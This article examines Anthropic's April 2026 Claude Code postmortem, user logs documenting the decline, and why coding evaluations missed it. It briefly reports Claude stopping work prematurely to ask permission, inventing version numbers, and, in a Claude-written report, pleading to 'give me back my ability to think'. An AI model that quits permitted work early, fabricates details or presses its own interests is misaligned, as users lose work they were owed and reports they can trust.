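# What Anthropic changed after the April 2026 Claude Code quality postmortem

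## The three regressions and the list of promises

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. A programmer describes a task in a terminal window, and the software reads the project's files, edits code and runs commands until the task is done. In March and April 2026, a growing number of users complained of regressions, meaning changes that make a product worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, is Anthropic's postmortem, an engineering account of what went wrong and why. It attributes the complaints to three separate changes Anthropic had made to the product and ends with a list of things the company would do differently.

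### What goes into a request

A language model such as Claude Opus or Claude Sonnet takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test by itself. The software around the model, which engineers call a harness, does these things. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The harness runs the test suite at the model's request and returns the error output. The model then searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them and has the harness run the tests again. Every result goes back to the model before it picks the next step, so one instruction can set off dozens of requests. In Anthropic's terms, a turn runs from a user's message to the end of the reply, and a session is a whole conversation.

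The model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to send everything the model needs each time. The system prompt comes first, with standing instructions on how to use tools, behave safely and format replies. The project's instructions come next, from a file named CLAUDE.md that programmers write for their codebase. The history follows, with the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, the commands it ran and their results. It normally also includes the model's thinking, the reasoning text it writes before answering or acting. If the harness leaves the thinking out, the model still has a record of its earlier edits but not of its reasons for them.

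Claude Code sends the model a setting for reasoning effort along with the text. This setting controls how much the model thinks, and its levels are low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic tells subscribers on a help page that higher effort gives more thorough responses but takes longer and uses more tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure text. Tokens count against a subscriber's five-hour and weekly usage limits. Users who don't change the level with a command get Anthropic's default.

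Most of each request repeats the one before it, so Anthropic temporarily stores the processed start of the prompt. This is called prompt caching, and it makes the next request cheaper and faster. The stored copy expires after a period of inactivity, and the next request then has to process the whole history again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team described an extreme case on Hacker News. A user with 900,000 tokens of history who paused for an hour would use up a significant share of their usage limit with the next message.

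Each of the three changes altered one part of this package. The first lowered the effort setting, the second removed thinking from the history, and the third added a line to the system prompt. The models did not change. In a blog post with the same title as the postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) also concluded that the fault was in the harness.

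That also explains why the problems affected the products Anthropic named: Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The Agent SDK is a package for building other applications on Claude Code's machinery. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, it runs the same loop and includes a Claude Code program. Cowork applies the same kind of agent to office work. The API, which outside programs use to call the models directly, was unaffected because those programs assemble their own requests. People who run Claude Code itself and pay through an API key were not exempt, because their requests also pass through the harness.

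### The timeline

The table gives the dates in the postmortem, with version numbers where Anthropic's release notes or the postmortem supply them.

| Change | Shipped | Undone | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March (v2.1.68) | 7 April (v2.1.94) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old thinking cleared from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April (v2.1.101) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
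| Brevity instruction in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April (v2.1.116) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

**Default effort.** Opus 4.6 launched in Claude Code in February with high effort as the default. For some users, the model thought for so long that the interface looked frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. It restored the high default after users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent.

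The release notes show that these dates do not hold for every customer. The 4 March entry in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) covers only Opus 4.6, and only subscribers to Max, the more expensive individual plan, and Team, a business plan. The 7 April entry restores high effort for Team and Enterprise customers, people paying by API key and those using Claude through other companies' clouds, but does not mention individual subscribers. An entry of 22 April, in the later edition of the notes from Anthropic (2026), raises the default to high for Pro and Max subscribers on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and adds "(was medium)". The postmortem's statement that Anthropic had resolved all three issues by 20 April was therefore two days early for these subscribers. Those who had switched to Opus 4.7 had a higher default, xhigh, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude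 Code*.

**Cleared thinking.** When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to drop the older thinking once. Because of a coding error, it dropped older thinking on every later turn too. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes the error also caused some users to reach their usage limits sooner than they expected. Neither the change nor the fix appears in the release notes for 26 March or v2.1.101, so the postmortem is the only source for both dates.

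**Brevity instruction.** Opus 4.7 tends to write longer responses than its predecessor. To counter this, Anthropic added word limits to the system prompt, and also applied them to the two older models. Later, broader testing showed a 3% drop on one evaluation (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for both Opus models, and Anthropic removed the instruction. The release notes for the version that removed it, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.116*, have two dozen entries, none about the instruction.

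InfoQ reported that a Reddit user still found brevity instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic announced that it had removed its word limits. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not those limits, so Anthropic probably removed the limits and kept older requests for brevity. Those requests may still matter, because Anthropic wrote that the limits hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes.

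By the postmortem's dates, the first two regressions overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none of the three was active between 10 and 16 April. But the release notes indicate that some customers fared worse. A Max subscriber who stayed on Opus 4.6 and didn't change the effort setting worked at medium effort for seven weeks, from 4 March to 22 April. During that time, the thinking error could affect any session left idle for a period of 15 days, and the word limits applied for four days. A Team customer who switched to Opus 4.7 was affected differently. Anthropic noted that the changes reached different slices of traffic on different schedules, and that together they looked like broad, inconsistent decline.

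On 23 April the company published the postmortem and reset the usage limits of all subscribers.

### One misjudged trade-off, one bug, one unmeasured cost

Press reports often gave all three changes a single label. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* listed "three separate bugs" among its key points, and LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) referred to "engineering missteps". InfoQ's "three overlapping product changes" is more accurate, because only the thinking error was a bug in the sense of code that behaves differently from what its developers intended.

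The lower effort default worked as planned, so it would have passed a test of whether the software did what its designers specified. Anthropic had tested medium effort, found it slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, and explained the change to users in a dialog in the product. But users cared more about the lost quality, and less about the saved time, than the company had assumed.

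The code that cleared old thinking did not do what the design specified, which is the sort of fault that code review and automated tests exist to find. But the bug accounts only for the repeated clearing. Correct code would still have removed older reasoning once from every session left idle for an hour. Willison had 11 such sessions open when he wrote his post, and he estimated that he spends more time in stale sessions than in fresh ones. One Hacker News commenter, whom InfoQ quoted, suspected that Anthropic wanted to save money and that "latency" was a convenient excuse. The postmortem gives latency as the reason in its summary and the user's cost of resuming a session in its detailed account. These reasons are compatible, since reprocessing a long history is both slow and expensive. Whether a single clearing would have been a worthwhile tradeoff is a separate question, more like the decision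 about effort.

The brevity instruction belongs in a third category. Nobody has reported that it malfunctioned. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and its evaluations showed no loss, but there was one, which they missed because they did not include the tasks that would have revealed it. Anthropic therefore made the April change without knowing that it was giving anything up, unlike the March change, where it understood the tradeoff but misjudged how much users would mind.

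The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of failure can be useless against another. A careful reviewer can spot a flag that stays on when it should reset, but can't tell from reading an English sentence about word counts that it will lower scores on a coding evaluation by 3%. Neither review nor testing would have shown Anthropic how its customers weigh waiting time against quality.

### Twelve promises

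The postmortem's closing section contains twelve commitments, counting separately those that Anthropic combined in one sentence. Anthropic did not match each commitment to a failure, so the matches in the middle column below are inferred from its account of each incident. The last column is based on the verb tense Anthropic used for each commitment.

| Promise | Failure it answers | Status on 23 April 2026 |
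|---|---|---|
| Have a larger share of staff use the public build, the exact version that customers run | Thinking bug, which staff use did not expose | Intended |
| Improve Code Review, an automated reviewer in which Claude agents examine proposed code changes | Thinking bug, which passed human and automated review | Under way: Anthropic was adding support for more code repositories as context |
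| Ship the improved Code Review to customers | None of the three directly | Intended |
| Run a broad suite of evaluations, model by model, for every system prompt change | Brevity instruction | Intended |
| Continue ablations, which remove one line of the prompt at a time to measure its effect | Brevity instruction, whose cost came to light this way | Under way |
| Build tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit | Brevity instruction | Done |
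| Add guidance that a change meant for one model should reach only that model | Brevity instruction, which also reached the two older models | Done |
| Add soak periods, in which a change runs for a fixed time before wider release | Default effort; possibly the other two | Intended |
| Use a broader evaluation suite for changes that could reduce intelligence | Default effort and brevity instruction | Intended |
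| Add gradual rollouts, which extend a change to growing shares of users | Default effort; possibly the other two | Intended |
| Explain product decisions through a new account on X, @ClaudeDevs | Poor information about all three | Done |
| Post the same updates in central threads on GitHub, the site where users file bug reports | Poor information about all three | Intended |

Three of the twelve promises were done the day the postmortem was published, two were under way and seven were intentions. The finished ones were among the less demanding. Outsiders could see the X account but not the review tools, which were internal. The guidance on model-specific changes went into Anthropic's own CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the model that helps write the code. It does not technically prevent a change from reaching the wrong model.

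None of the promises has a deadline or a number. Anthropic gave neither a starting figure nor a target for "a larger share" of staff, and it did not specify the length of a soak period, the stages of a gradual rollout or the contents of the broad evaluation suite. LeadDev's article held up the list's specificity as a standard for the industry. That praise is fair for the types of control, which Anthropic named, but harder to justify for the amounts. Without amounts, an outsider can at most establish that a control exists.

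The promises on soak periods, broader evaluations and gradual rollouts are also limited to "any change that could trade off against intelligence", so someone at Anthropic has to recognise that possibility beforehand. The change to the effort default would have qualified easily, since the company's own tests had shown a small loss. The other two changes might not have, because Anthropic regarded the clearing of old thinking as an efficiency improvement and had several weeks of clean results for the brevity instruction. The separate promise to evaluate every system prompt change has no such condition, so it would have covered the brevity instruction.

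Some press coverage described Anthropic's commitments as firmer than they were. InfoQ wrote that Anthropic would "require" more staff to use public builds, but the company had said it would "ensure" that a larger share did. The Decoder reported that every system prompt change would have to pass a broad set of evaluations. Anthropic promised to run the evaluations but did not name a score that a change would need for release.

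## How users detected the decline

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The most detailed evidence came from customers. On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page, titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". She used the account stellaraccident, which she had linked to on LinkedIn three weeks earlier, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

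Laurenzo leads engineers who work on open-source AI compilers, programs that translate AI models into code for particular chips. *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* names Ben Vanik, who maintains one of those compilers, as her collaborator. Vanik posted the full analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, under the name benvanik (2026).

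### Counting what the model did

Claude Code saves a log of each session on the user's computer. The log includes every tool call, meaning each time the model has the harness read or edit a file or run a command. Vanik had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse 6,852 of these logs from 30 January to 1 April, which contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of thinking.

The main measure was file reads per edit. In early February, the model typically read the file it was about to change, looked at related files and tests, searched for other uses of the same code, and then made a small edit. By mid-March, it often read only the file it was changing, or went straight to editing.

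| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait", "actually") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Another measure came from a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs automatically when the model is about to end its turn. Vanik's script searched the model's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue?", "good stopping point" and "known limitation". If it found one, it blocked the stop and told the model to continue, at most once per turn to avoid an endless loop. By Vanik's count, the hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before then.

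Vanik proposed that Anthropic monitor such counts across its users, because they could reveal a decline before people filed bug reports. The proposal makes sense because when a model edits code it hasn't read, the user or a failing test will often catch the mistake, and the task may still end in working code. Users first have to supervise the model more, which a record of completed tasks doesn't show. A session also contains hundreds of tool calls but perhaps one outcome, so a change in the model's behavior can be detected from fewer sessions.

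The logs are weak evidence that the metrics gave advance warning of the decline. Reads per edit did fall in mid-February, about three weeks before the 8 March complaint that Vanik used to date the regression. But the hook recorded its first violations on 8 March, so it provided no earlier signal. Fewer reads also don't always mean worse work, because exploring unfamiliar code takes more reading than finishing a feature. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the partial first week of the logs to 6.3 the following week, without any complaint from Vanik.

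### Weaknesses in the comparison

The analysis compares two periods and has no control group, such as engineers who used an unchanged version of Claude Code on the same tasks. The logs are apparently Vanik's alone, since he calls them "my extensive data". TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* quoted Laurenzo as writing that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but she did not publish the other engineers' logs.

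The baseline is small because Claude had deleted Vanik's January logs, leaving only two weeks of good work for comparison. In those weeks the model made 72 edits to files it had not read, or 6.2% of all its edits, which implies a total of about 1,160. The same calculation gives more than 14,000 edits for each of the two later periods.

Vanik's workload also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler. In early March he began running five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. More sessions would produce more stop-hook violations per day even if the model behaved as before. The rates in the table are more reliable because they are adjusted for the number of edits or tool calls, but they still compare different projects.

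The hook's count of zero violations during the good period is the least reliable figure. Vanik added each phrase to the hook after the model had tried to stop early, and he described the hook as unnecessary during the good period. It therefore probably did not exist for much of the time counted as having no violations. The model's behavior may have changed less sharply than the jump from zero to ten violations a day suggests.

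Claude wrote the report, including a closing note in which it asks Anthropic to "give me back my ability to think". Commenters on Hacker News found it odd to rely on a tool to explain its own failings. Most of the measures are mechanical counts, which don't depend on Claude's opinion of itself, but the sums contain errors. The five categories of stop-hook violation add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, but the stated total is 173.

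The cost figures are less reliable. The report estimates that Vanik's usage would have cost $345 in February and $42,121 in March at API prices, although he typed about as many prompts in each month. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an independent analysis by developers of another coding setup, presented the increase as the cost of endless corrections. But Vanik attributed a five- to tenfold increase to his planned expansion, and his busiest day was 7 March, just before the period he called degraded. The February total of 1,498 API requests is also hard to believe, since the report's other figures imply about 16,000 tool calls between 30 January and 12 February alone.

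The decline is still real, since four rates moved a lot in the same direction. But these limitations make its size uncertain, and the logs aren't enough to determine its cause.

### Hidden thinking and adaptive thinking

Laurenzo and Vanik blamed the decline on a reduction in thinking, which they believed Anthropic had then hidden. The thinking text disappeared from Vanik's new logs between 5 and 12 March because of a header called redact-thinking-2026-02-12, an extra line in each request to the model.

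They estimated how much the model still thought from the length of the signature, a string of characters that accompanies each thinking block and stays in the log when the text is gone. In 7,146 blocks that still had their text, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971. They estimated that the median block was about 2,200 characters long up to 8 February, 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March. The estimate assumes that Anthropic did not change how it makes signatures, which an outsider can't check.

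Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub on 6 April and repeated the reply on Hacker News as bcherny. He wrote that the header changed only the display. It saved time by skipping summaries of the thinking, and users could turn the summaries back on. But it also left thinking text out of locally stored logs, so Claude might have examined those logs and wrongly concluded that the thinking had stopped.

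Cherny then named two changes that had affected how much the model thought. The first was adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6. Older models had a fixed thinking budget, whereas Opus 4.6 could vary how long it thought on each turn. Cherny wrote that this tended to work better than fixed budgets "across the board", but gave no figures. The second was the medium effort default, which he dated to 3 March and the postmortem dated to 4 March. He advised users who wanted more thinking to raise the effort setting.

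Cherny's explanation of the header is plausible, but it addresses only part of the analysis. Vanik's logs contained all the thinking text until 4 March, and the estimated 67% drop had already happened by then, so missing text cannot explain it. Cherny didn't deny that drop. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) summarised his position as a claim that Anthropic had not reduced the model's reasoning, but in his own comment that denial was about the header.

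The change to the default effort level can't explain the February drop either, because it came later. Adaptive thinking is the only cause Cherny offered whose timing matches the drop.

### Decline at high effort

Users soon objected that raising the effort setting did not help. Vanik wrote on Hacker News that he had seen the decline with effort at max and adaptive thinking disabled. Laurenzo reported that her team had found no combination of effort settings that stopped the model from taking the easiest path. Nolan quoted Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had also set effort to max and found Claude Code "extremely sloppy". But one Hacker News commenter had not had a bad session since switching to max.

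Cherny asked for examples, and a user sent him five sessions. About five hours after his first reply, Cherny reported that every request in them had used high effort, so the default effort setting was not the cause. The model had invented a version number for a payment service, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages. It had produced no thinking on those turns, while the turns with deep thinking were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allocating too little thinking, and suggested turning the feature off while Anthropic investigated.

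Anthropic's own records linked particular errors to missing thinking, which is the most direct evidence that adaptive thinking caused harm. But this evidence comes from one user's sessions. That user reported similarly poor results after turning adaptive thinking off, while another user wrote that turning it off made a huge difference.

The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes. It does disclose the thinking bug of 26 March, which nobody in the discussion knew about and which raising the effort setting would not have prevented. The bug had been in the product for 11 days when Cherny replied to Laurenzo. *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Cherny was asked on GitHub whether he knew of internal changes that could have caused the regression, and said there were none.

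A 24 April update to *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the turns without thinking may actually have been caused by this bug, because a session that discards its reasoning looks from the outside like one that produced none. This is possible but doesn't fit Cherny's description well, since the bug removed thinking from earlier turns and he had described turns on which the model emitted none. Anthropic has not said which account is right.

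The bug also doesn't fit most of Vanik's data well. His stop-hook record ends on 25 March, the day before the bug shipped. The bug could have contributed to the later rise in interruptions, from 5.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls. But Anthropic found that an unrelated change in how it displayed thinking had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The postmortem doesn't identify the display change as the header in Laurenzo's complaint.

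### The unexplained weeks in February

The earliest change in the postmortem dates from 4 March, but Laurenzo blamed the February updates in her title, and the weekly figures support that timing. Reads per edit were 5.2 in the week of 9 February, 2.8 the week after, and 3.2 in the last week of the month. Most of the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 therefore came before any of the three changes and before Anthropic began to hide thinking text.

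Adaptive thinking is an obvious possible cause of the drop in thinking length, but it launched together with a new model. The baseline for thinking length ends on 8 February, the day before the launch date Cherny gives, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between Opus 4.6 and an older model that behaved differently. Vanik's report does not separate the models. Adaptive thinking is also designed to reduce thinking on easy turns, so a shorter median is expected and is a fault only if thinking also falls on hard turns.

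Vanik's results may also have changed because the work moved from exploring code to changing it, or because several small effects combined. Some people on Hacker News reported the same decline while using Claude models through other harnesses, which would point away from Claude Code's own software. Those accounts are anecdotal, but they fit a change in the model or its thinking mode better than they fit the postmortem's explanation. Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing the evaluations of adaptive thinking that Cherny mentioned. It kept the feature, and its 16 April guide to Opus 4.7 explains how to use it.

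Many users had another theory, that Anthropic was short of computing power and was deliberately making its models worse. Nolan reported outages and tighter usage limits at peak hours, which suggest that capacity was strained. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to meet demand, and Anthropic repeated in the postmortem that it never does so intentionally. Lowering the default effort level saved tokens, but Anthropic disclosed that change and gave other reasons for it.

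The hour-by-hour breakdown in Vanik's report gives no good reason to believe in throttling, although it appeared to be the best evidence for it. Before the thinking text disappeared, the longest hourly median signature was 2.6 times the shortest. Afterwards the ratio was 8.8, which Claude took as a sign that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to load. But the highest median came from an hour with only 13 thinking blocks, and leaving out that hour and another with 50 brings the ratio back to 2.6. Thinking was also shorter outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what users had suspected.

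Fortune (2026) quoted a user who appreciated the postmortem but did not trust that it covered every issue. That doubt is reasonable for the February complaints.

### What the logs made possible

People have complained since at least GPT-4 that AI models get worse after launch, and one Hacker News commenter attributed this to novelty wearing off and expectations rising. Old logs can help show whether a model has actually declined, which users can't establish from memory. Vanik still had his logs from early February, but most users did not, because Claude Code deletes old logs by default, after 20 days according to Vanik. A user on that setting would have had no logs from before mid-March by the time Laurenzo filed her issue.

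Vanik also gave the model long jobs that ran for 30 minutes or more and changed many files. The model has to retain its plan and instructions throughout such jobs, so a loss of reasoning does more damage than in a short exchange. His workload grew, but much of the code and the rules for writing it stayed the same. His CLAUDE.md file had more than 5,000 words of conventions, and he could see when Claude began to break them, for example by using abbreviated variable names that the file prohibited.

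Anthropic knew what it had changed and when, and could check a customer's effort setting, but it had less evidence about the quality of the work. Cherny said in the bcherny thread that a bug report lets Anthropic see the conversation, and he asked users for reports so that his team could tell a real issue from ordinary variance. The postmortem mentions user feedback, staff use and evaluations as evidence, but no counts of reads, interruptions or early stops among customers. None of the twelve promises includes Vanik's proposal to monitor these counts, although a gradual rollout would need some such measure to detect harm.

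## Why internal evaluations missed the decline

Anthropic already had evaluations for Claude Code when the complaints began. An article on its engineering blog says the team first relied on feedback from staff and outside users, then wrote evals for narrow qualities such as concision and file edits, and later for more complex behaviors such as over-engineering. The same article describes teams without evals as "flying blind" when users report that an agent feels worse, because they can't tell a real regression from noise. The Claude Code team had the same problem in March 2026 despite its evals.

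Noisy feedback and staggered release dates made the complaints hard to interpret, and Anthropic wrote in the postmortem that its evals did not at first reproduce the problems. Evals and staff use failed to catch the thinking bug and the brevity instruction. Tests of the third change, medium effort, did show a loss, which Anthropic accepted, so InfoQ was only partly right to conclude that evals and staff use had missed all three.

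Four causes can explain this record: the evals did not cover the affected situations, averages diluted losses that affected a minority of sessions, random noise hid small losses, and Anthropic misjudged a loss it had measured. Anthropic's account directly supports the first and last explanations. The company has not published the size of its evals or their margins of error, so outsiders can only estimate how much dilution and noise contributed.

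### Coverage

Most coding evals work like a timed exam. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), each task in Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work, has an instruction, a prepared environment, a known correct solution, grading code that runs after the agent stops, and limits on time, memory and processors. Every trial starts with no history from earlier ones.

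The thinking bug appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle and then resumed. An agent in an ordinary benchmark starts with an empty history and works without a break until it stops, so the code that clears old thinking never runs. The bug therefore does not change the expected score, and running the benchmark more times would not reveal it.

Academic evals often leave out history management. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses harnesses that only add to the conversation, and leaves the effects of shortening it to future work. *EvoWeb* (2026) comes closer to daily use. Its agents receive ten successive requests about one web application, and the code and conversation persist between requests. To expose the thinking bug, a tester would still have to insert a pause of over an hour, or move the harness's clock forward, and then score the later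 requests. The test would also have to run in Claude Code, whereas *EvoWeb* uses OpenHands, which manages the history in its own way.

The harness also affects ordinary scores. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) cites Terminal-Bench results in which changing only the harness, at the same effort setting, shifted Opus 4.7's score by 2.8 percentage points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 5.1. It therefore requires developers to measure their baseline in the exact harness and version they intend to compare. An eval that calls the model directly through the API would have missed all three of Anthropic's regressions, because it bypasses the software that contained them. The postmortem does not specify which build Anthropic's evals used.

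Coverage also depends on what the grader checks. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives agents real issues from open-source projects and runs automated tests on their fixes. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, compared those test results with project maintainers' decisions on whether to accept the code. The acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points lower than the automated score, with both figures adjusted to the results for the reference solutions. A harness change that makes code clumsier without breaking the tests could therefore annoy users but leave the score unchanged.

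An eval can even give a harmful change a better score. A concision eval of the kind Anthropic describes would presumably have scored the 16 April word limits as an improvement, since they were meant to shorten text. Only a test of the coding work itself could show how the limits harmed it.

### Dilution

In a hypothetical example, a regression lowers the success rate from 70% to 50%, but only in the 10% of sessions that users resume after a long break. The average success rate is then 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%, which is only 2 points lower than before. In general, the average falls by the drop in the affected sessions multiplied by their share of all sessions.

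An average score doesn't show how much the loss varies between users. A programmer who leaves sessions open overnight and resumes them each morning would see most of the 20-point loss, while a colleague who starts a new session for every task would notice nothing. Their accounts of the product would differ, but both would be accurate. In *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, a Hacker News thread about Laurenzo's complaint, StanAngeloff asked whether others had seen a decline, and the answers split in roughly this way. One developer who breaks work into narrow tasks, each with its own commit, hadn't run into such problems. Others described abandoned plans and crude shortcuts in longer work. Nobody in the thread could know which of the changes had reached them.

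Anthropic could have corrected for the dilution by comparing resumed sessions before and after 26 March, or subscribers on the default effort setting before and after 4 March. But someone would first have had to think of separating sessions by idle time, and the team had little reason to do that for a change it regarded as an efficiency improvement. Overlapping changes also make such comparisons harder, because comparing by date alone mixes their effects.

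### Noise

A language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Because of this variation, the number of attempts needed to detect a loss grows quickly as the loss gets smaller. Suppose an old version solves 70% of tasks and a new one solves 67%. These rates are illustrative, but Anthropic later traced a drop of about 3 points to the brevity instruction. A typical test would accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real.

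If each version runs on its own random sample of tasks, the number of runs per version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much pass-or-fail results vary by chance. For success rates of 0.70 and 0.67, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.4311 / 0.0009, or about 3,800 runs per version.

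Running both versions on the same tasks is more efficient, because hard tasks are then equally hard for both. Only tasks with different outcomes carry information. Suppose the versions differ on 15% of tasks: the old one alone solves 9%, and the new one alone solves 6%. With d for the share that differ (0.15) and δ for the loss (0.03), the number of tasks is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

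This gives about 1,300 tasks, each run once per version. The table applies both formulas to falls of other sizes, again with invented rates.

| Fall in success rate | Runs per version, separate samples | Shared tasks, if 15% of outcomes differ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | 350 | 110 |
| 70% to 67% | 3,800 | 1,300 |
| 70% to 68% | 8,400 | 2,900 |
| 70% to 69% | 33,000 | 11,800 |

By the same arithmetic, a decline is harder to detect when affected sessions are averaged with unaffected ones. In the resumed-session example, detecting the 2-point fall in the average takes 8,400 sessions per version, but about 90 resumed sessions are enough to detect the 20-point fall among them. A random sample of 900 sessions would contain that many.

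The assumption that 15% of outcomes differ is realistic for a fairly consistent agent. In one setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the model Devstral-2 solved 49% of tasks on all five attempts and 76% on at least one. It therefore solved about 27% of tasks on some attempts but not others, which implies that two identical runs would disagree on 11 to 14% of tasks. For a weaker model, DeepSWE-preview, the implied disagreement is 15 to 20%.

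### How noisy coding evals are

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses, at two settings each, ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each of the twelve configurations, the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable next token, did not remove the variation. The way servers process requests in batches and divide work among chips introduces small numerical differences.

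Such differences grow as an agent works. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's thinking was identical for 93 tokens, until one run proposed to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first run searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, at the median level of noise, detecting a 2-point change takes about nine full runs per version and a 1-point change takes 36. A 3-point change takes four runs, or 2,000 attempts, by their method. That is fewer than 3,800 attempts because every run uses the same 500 tasks, which also means the result holds only for those tasks.

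These were open-weight models, weaker than Claude. *EvoWeb* repeated its evaluation three times for several Claude models and found that some varied much more between runs than others. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The smallest gaps between tiers of models were around 0.05, only twice the standard deviation of the noisiest models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises teams to measure how much scores vary in their own setup before treating a difference of 2 or 3 points as real. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) does this by running each baseline three times to establish a noise floor. It then judges single runs of changed agents against that floor, assuming that the change has not altered the noise itself.

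Three runs provide limited evidence even for that. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested six combinations of coding agent and model, running each 52 times on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical variation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each combination ranked the weaker one first 28 to 44% of the time. Ranking the agents reliably on this one task would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

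A team that can't do so many runs can choose its tasks better. Conn analysed DeepSWE, a benchmark with 113 long tasks, and found that only 22 met a threshold for how reliably the result of a single run tracked the full score. Tasks that an agent almost never solves are especially useless for finding regressions, because its score on them is already near zero and can barely fall.

The computers that run an eval also add noise. Buchanan and colleagues audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28, although reviewers had checked the tasks carefully before release. In about 12 of those, a software package, website or online service had changed since the task was written. An unchanged agent can therefore fail such a task today after passing it last month. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that lifting the benchmark's time and memory limits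 raised success rates by 5 to 10 points, mostly through a handful of projects that kept timing out.

Time limits can distort tests of reasoning effort. Buchanan and colleagues attribute more than half of failed Terminal-Bench trials to timeouts, and a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared when the limit was longer. A model at medium effort works faster, so it should time out less often. In a timed eval, that gain could offset some of the harm from shallower thinking, and the eval would then understate the loss for users with no time limit. Anthropic has not disclosed whether its tests of medium effort had time limits.

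### Judgment

Anthropic reported that its internal tests did show a small loss of intelligence at medium effort. But medium effort was also faster on most tasks, avoided the occasional very long waits and made users' allowances last longer. Anthropic weighed these results and chose the faster setting.

An eval can measure how much time medium effort saves and how many more tasks fail, but not how long users take to repair each failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that medium effort saves one minute per task and causes two extra failures in every hundred tasks. Over a hundred tasks, users save 100 minutes and have two more failures to repair, so they save time overall only if the average repair takes less than 50 minutes. Someone writing short scripts would probably gain from the change, but an engineer who discovers after an afternoon's work that the agent has broken a compiler would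 lose heavily. The same eval result can therefore justify opposite defaults for different customers.

More runs would have made the estimate of the loss more precise, but they would not have shown how much a failure mattered to customers. Anthropic gave its result for "the majority of tasks", so the effect on the rest is unclear. If the loss was concentrated in the hardest work, it mostly affected the customers who depended most on Claude Code, and a small average loss was a poor predictor of their reaction. Anthropic could have learned how much failures mattered by asking customers or by observing how much more often they had to correct the agent.

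### Detecting silent changes in hosted models

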